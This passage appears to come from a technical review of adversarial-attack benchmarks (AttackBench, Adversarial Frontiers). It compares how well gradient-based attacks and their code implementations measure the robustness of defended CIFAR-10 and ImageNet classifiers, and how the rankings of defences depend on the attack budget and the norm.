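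The five CIFAR-10 models are an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a network with a certified defence, one with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, one with k-winners-take-all units, and one adversarially trained on augmented data. A k-winners network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so its scores jump as the input changes and its gradients are unreliable for attacks. The four ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

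### The leaders in each norm

The table gives the three highest optimality scores in each norm, averaged over the models for each dataset. A score of 100% would mean that an attack found the shortest known perturbation for every image.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5%, VFGA 71.2% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9%, FMN 90.4% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, targeted APGD 94.8% |
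| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9%, targeted APGD 92.2% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1%, basic iterative method 97.3% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5%, basic iterative method 94.6% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

Only ℓ0 has a clear winner. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the top five attacks are within 2.1 percentage points of one another. APGD does well even though it is a fixed-budget attack and splits its passes among ten runs of a budget search. Its main disadvantage is speed. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, it took about 1,090 seconds, while PDPGD scored almost as high in 340 seconds. VFGA, a sparse attack that stops early, needed only about 400 passes per image on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it succeeded on just 64% of the images.

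Some attacks ranked lower on average because they did badly on one or two networks. In ℓ2, ALMA tied for first on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 98.9% and came first on the adversarially trained one with 98.4%. It missed the top five overall because it scored 62.5% on the confidence-calibrated network and 37.6% on the k-winners network. In ℓ∞, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on four of the five networks, but only 0.6% on the k-winners network. Without that network, its average would have been 97.8%, high enough for third place.

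FAB found adversarial perturbations for 99.9% of the images even on the k-winners network, but they were far too long. A likely reason is that FAB estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing a score gap by the length of a gradient. If the scores jump, the gradient at one point is little help in predicting the scores a short distance away. APGD uses the gradient only to choose a direction within a fixed budget, and it scored 93.2% on the same network. The choice between these attacks therefore depends on whether a tester expects masked gradients.

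Cinà and colleagues find that most of the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the length of the step. Most also change the step size during the run, usually by shrinking it, and none of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. Few of the leading attacks use momentum or the Adam optimiser.

These shared features correlate with high scores, but the benchmark did not add or remove them one at a time, so they may not be the cause. They are also not sufficient for a high score, since PDPGD has both and scored 39.3% in ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, less than half of FMN's score.

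AttackBench is not fully independent of the attacks it ranks. Three of its developers led papers on those attacks: Cinà on σ-zero, Rony on DDN and ALMA, and Pintor on FMN. Rony and Ben Ayed also wrote AdvLib, the library that supplied many of the best implementations. These overlaps don't show bias, and every attack had the same pass limit, but results from another group would be stronger evidence.

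### DeepFool against a single gradient step

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool scored an average of 46.8% in ℓ∞, well below the 62.9% of the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and takes one step. In ℓ2, where the one-step method follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, DeepFool scored slightly higher on average, 40.6% to 37.9%. Cinà and colleagues give the scores for individual networks behind these averages in their extended version.

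| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | One step, ℓ∞ | DeepFool, ℓ2 | One step, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.0% | 56.2% | 67.2% | 44.3% |
| Certified defence | 79.5% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 27.0% | 62.1% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| k-winners | 0.9% | 51.8% | 0.9% | 37.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 59.7% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Average | 46.8% | 62.9% | 40.6% | 37.9% |

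DeepFool did worse than the one-step method overall in ℓ∞, mainly because of its results on the confidence-calibrated and k-winners networks. It did better on the undefended network, and the two were nearly equal on the adversarially trained one. In ℓ2, DeepFool led on every network except the k-winners one.

AttackBench runs a budget search for every fixed-budget attack, including the one-step method. That method always computes its gradient at the original image, so changing the budget changes the length of the step but not its direction. Apart from clipping at the limits of the pixel range, its budget search is therefore a line search, and it removes nearly all of the overshoot. DeepFool had no final search, so its measured perturbations still include its overshoot.

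DeepFool had plenty of passes left for a line search, which needs only about ten. Its ℓ2 average was 511 passes, about a quarter of the limit, and the network with a certified defence raised that average because DeepFool used 1,995 passes there. On the other four networks it used between 101 and 181.

The results are evidence that DeepFool as released is a poor way to measure the robustness of defended networks. They don't show that a single gradient step points in a better direction than DeepFool's perturbation, because the comparison didn't include a run of DeepFool with a line search on the same networks. Such a run would also show how much of DeepFool's low score comes from overshoot.

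FAB's results partly substitute for the missing run. On the confidence-calibrated network, FAB scored 98.4% in ℓ∞ and DeepFool 27.0%, so linearising the boundary is not in itself the problem there. But FAB corrects both direction and overshoot, so its success doesn't show which correction mattered. On the k-winners network, FAB failed as badly as DeepFool despite its final search. This is only weak evidence that a search would not have helped DeepFool, because FAB's search interpolates between scores and works poorly when they jump.

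### How much the code matters

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the library ART scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to ART's extra random starts, which leave fewer passes for the budget search. The gap was much smaller in ℓ2 on the undefended network, where the original scored 97.9% and ART's version 95.8%.

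On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored only 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97.0% for AdvLib's version. The original code uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses the rescaled margin that also worked best for tuned FMN. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since the original code came first in ℓ1 on the same four networks. Cinà and colleagues report no run in which they changed only the loss.

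The tables for individual networks show other large differences that the paper doesn't explain. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the original FMN code averages 90.8%, or slightly less depending on the version, while the copy in the Foolbox library averages 53.9%. The Foolbox copy matches the original in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which suggests a problem specific to its ℓ2 implementation.

AdvLib's DDN also appears in two forms, one labelled "NQ", which probably means it skips rounding to whole pixel levels. On the undefended network, the NQ version scored 98.0% and the other 93.3%. On the adversarially trained network, where perturbations are usually much longer, the difference was only 0.3 points. One would expect this pattern from rounding, which does the most damage to short perturbations.

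Some programs did not merely perform badly but failed to run. Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors and describe three:

- the original Brendel-Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point
- DeepFool in the library TorchAttacks crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes
- FMN in Foolbox can crash in the ℓ0 norm when it projects a perturbation.

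A low score can therefore reflect a program's start-up procedure more than its search. On the undefended network in ℓ2, Foolbox's Brendel-Bethge attack made 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes. It succeeded on 5.4% of the images, about the share the network misclassifies without an attack, so it had barely started to move along the decision boundary. On the confidence-calibrated network in ℓ∞, where it computed gradients, it scored 90.7%.

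One of the benchmark's scores is also anomalous. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended network in ℓ∞ and succeeded on only about 5% of the images, yet it scored 66.0%, almost the same as DeepFool. An attack that finds nothing new should score close to zero under the benchmark's definition. Cinà and colleagues do not explain the figure, so there is little reason to trust scores for programs with very low success rates. DeepFool and the one-step method each succeeded on about 98% of the images, so this problem is less likely to affect their comparison.

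In these results, the safest implementations for testing a model are AdvLib's and the original ones, followed by Foolbox's in the norms where they match the originals. Implementations from ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust rarely rank among the best.

### A team of attacks with a fixed number of queries

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so different attacks found the shortest perturbation on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore rank combinations of attacks instead of single ones. They tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model and norm.

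Scionis and colleagues' pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks: PDPGD, its non-proximal version PDGD, FMN, APGDmin, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero. Each attack runs for up to 1,000 queries. Most can restart from five random points, and all can target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The researchers recorded the combination their greedy procedure had reached at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, so each larger set extends the smaller one.

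They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on the other 13. The average scores on the two groups always differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice of attacks was not tailored to particular models. But all the scores use a frontier built from the same pool, so running every attack and variant in full would give 100% by definition. A score of 99% therefore measures how little a team loses by leaving out most of the pool.

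DDN ranked first in ℓ2 on both datasets in AttackBench, but this allocation gives it no ℓ2 queries at any of the three sizes. With 4,000 queries, ALMA gets 1,000, PDGD 1,400 and APGDmin 1,600. The two results are compatible, because an attack can be excellent on average and still add nothing to a group of attacks that already finds equally short perturbations on the same images. Scionis and colleagues also tested only defended models, whereas AttackBench's averages include undefended ones.

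In ℓ∞, the smallest team contains only FMN and APGDmin. Most extra queries go to restarts, and PDPGD is included only at 12,000 queries, with 3,500 of them allotted to it. In ℓ0, where σ-zero dominates, the largest team scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on every held-out model.

### Results against AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the usual test for defences, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank them. It runs four attacks in sequence at one budget: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a ratio of score gaps, FAB, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Testers do not have to set any parameters. AutoAttack gives the model's accuracy at that budget but no distances for individual images.

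Scionis and colleagues compared their teams with AutoAttack over the whole robustness curve and at the standard budget for each dataset and norm. For CIFAR-10, these budgets are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞; for ImageNet, they are 40, 3.0 and 4/255. The table covers the 13 held-out models. "At least as strong" includes ties. The accuracy column gives the average difference at the standard budget, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

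| Norm | AutoAttack, average score | Team, 4,000 queries | Team, 12,000 queries | Larger team at least as strong, whole curve | Larger team at least as strong, standard budget | Accuracy under larger team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

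The teams have a clear advantage in ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3%, the 4,000-query team to 16.8%, and the 12,000-query team to 15.5%. AutoAttack had therefore overstated that model's robustness by almost five points.

In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains the better test at the standard budget. It was stronger than the team on eight of the 13 models and tied on four of the other five. The team's largest loss was on an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack left 32.2% accuracy after 3,244 queries per image and the team left 33.1% when allowed 12,000. Most of the differences are much smaller, and the average of 0.2 points corresponds to two images in 1,000. Scionis and colleagues note that they chose their teams for the whole curve, while AutoAttack concentrates on a single budget.

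The team's better results on the whole ℓ∞ curve are less certain than its losses at the standard budget, because only the curve results depend on interpolation. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The differences in score are often only a few tenths of a point, so this could affect some of the team's ten wins.

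On the held-out models, AutoAttack used between 219 and 3,682 queries per image in ℓ1 and between 372 and 7,006 in ℓ2, always fewer than 12,000. But each AutoAttack run gives only one point on the curve that the team produces in full. AutoAttack needs fewer queries for a single ℓ∞ figure at a standard budget, while the team is better for a full curve or an ℓ2 test.

The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, it can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Some attacks fail badly on one such defence, the k-winners network in AttackBench. AutoAttack is partly protected because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and could be added to the pool.

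### Model rankings that change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking from one budget to another. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

The ranking of two models at the standard budget can reverse at larger ones. On CIFAR-10, at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together kept 58.9%. Beyond some larger budget, the second network is more accurate. Such reversals are less common in ℓ∞, where Scionis and colleagues observed only one, between two ImageNet models.

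Some changes in the rankings probably matter little in practice. At very small budgets, the order mostly reflects accuracy on unperturbed images, and at very large ones every model's accuracy is close to zero. Models with similar accuracy can also swap places because of a few images. In ℓ∞, for example, two of the leading CIFAR-10 models both kept 67.8% accuracy at the standard budget.

Scionis and colleagues built a defence frontier to rank defences without choosing a budget. For each image, the frontier uses the largest distance that the attack team found on any of the models. A model's score is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier. The two CIFAR-10 networks whose curves cross score 59.5% and 60.4% in ℓ2, and the higher score belongs to the network that was 12 points behind at the standard budget. The score still involves a choice, since it gives large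 perturbations as much weight as small ones.

Model rankings also depend on the norm. The model that ranks first on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ ranks 16th of 20 in ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks first in ℓ1 and third in ℓ2, but 16th in ℓ∞.

The ranking was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with 4,000 queries first and rejecting it if its curve already lies below that of an established model tested with 12,000. Further queries can only lower the new model's curve. But they could also lower the established model's curve, so the rule shows only that the new model is less robust than the established model's measured robustness, which may be higher than its true robustness.

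### How the attack papers' own tables hold up

The benchmark results match much of what attack developers had reported. On a standard WideResNet-28-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that ALMA, DDN, FAB and FMN produce ℓ2 perturbations of similar median length and that DeepFool's are much longer. On AttackBench's undefended network of the same design, the best versions of those four attacks scored between 96.9% and 98.9%, and DeepFool scored 67.2%. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 96.0% within 2,000 passes, which suggests that most of its usual 90,000 gradients are unnecessary on such a network.

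The results for the primal-dual attack are more mixed. Matyasko and Chau reported its largest gains in ℓ1 and ℓ0. AttackBench confirms its strength in ℓ1, but the attack scored only 39.3% in ℓ0 on CIFAR-10. The original experiments allowed far more gradients per image than AttackBench does. The ℓ0 step itself may also be a weakness. Scionis and colleagues replaced it with a smoother one to get sparser perturbations, and their greedy procedure gave the modified attack 600 of the first 4,000 queries.

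Neither AttackBench nor *Adversarial Frontiers* includes SuperDeepFool, so neither benchmark provides a check on it. In August 2025, the AttackBench website still listed the original totals of 20 attacks and 102 implementations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up published that December, summarises the same 102 implementations and adds no new attacks.

SuperDeepFool's developers tested it inside AutoAttack by substituting it for the targeted version of APGD. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, standard AutoAttack used an average of 721 to 1,469 gradients per image, depending on the network, while the modified version used 432 to 715. Accuracy under the modified attack was equal or lower on five networks and 0.8 points higher on the sixth.

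On two of the networks, the accuracy was about four points lower than under the original AutoAttack, which would be a substantial improvement. Four points would be about 40 images out of 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD differed on only a handful of the 1,000 images. The saving in computation is better supported, since it appears on all six networks.
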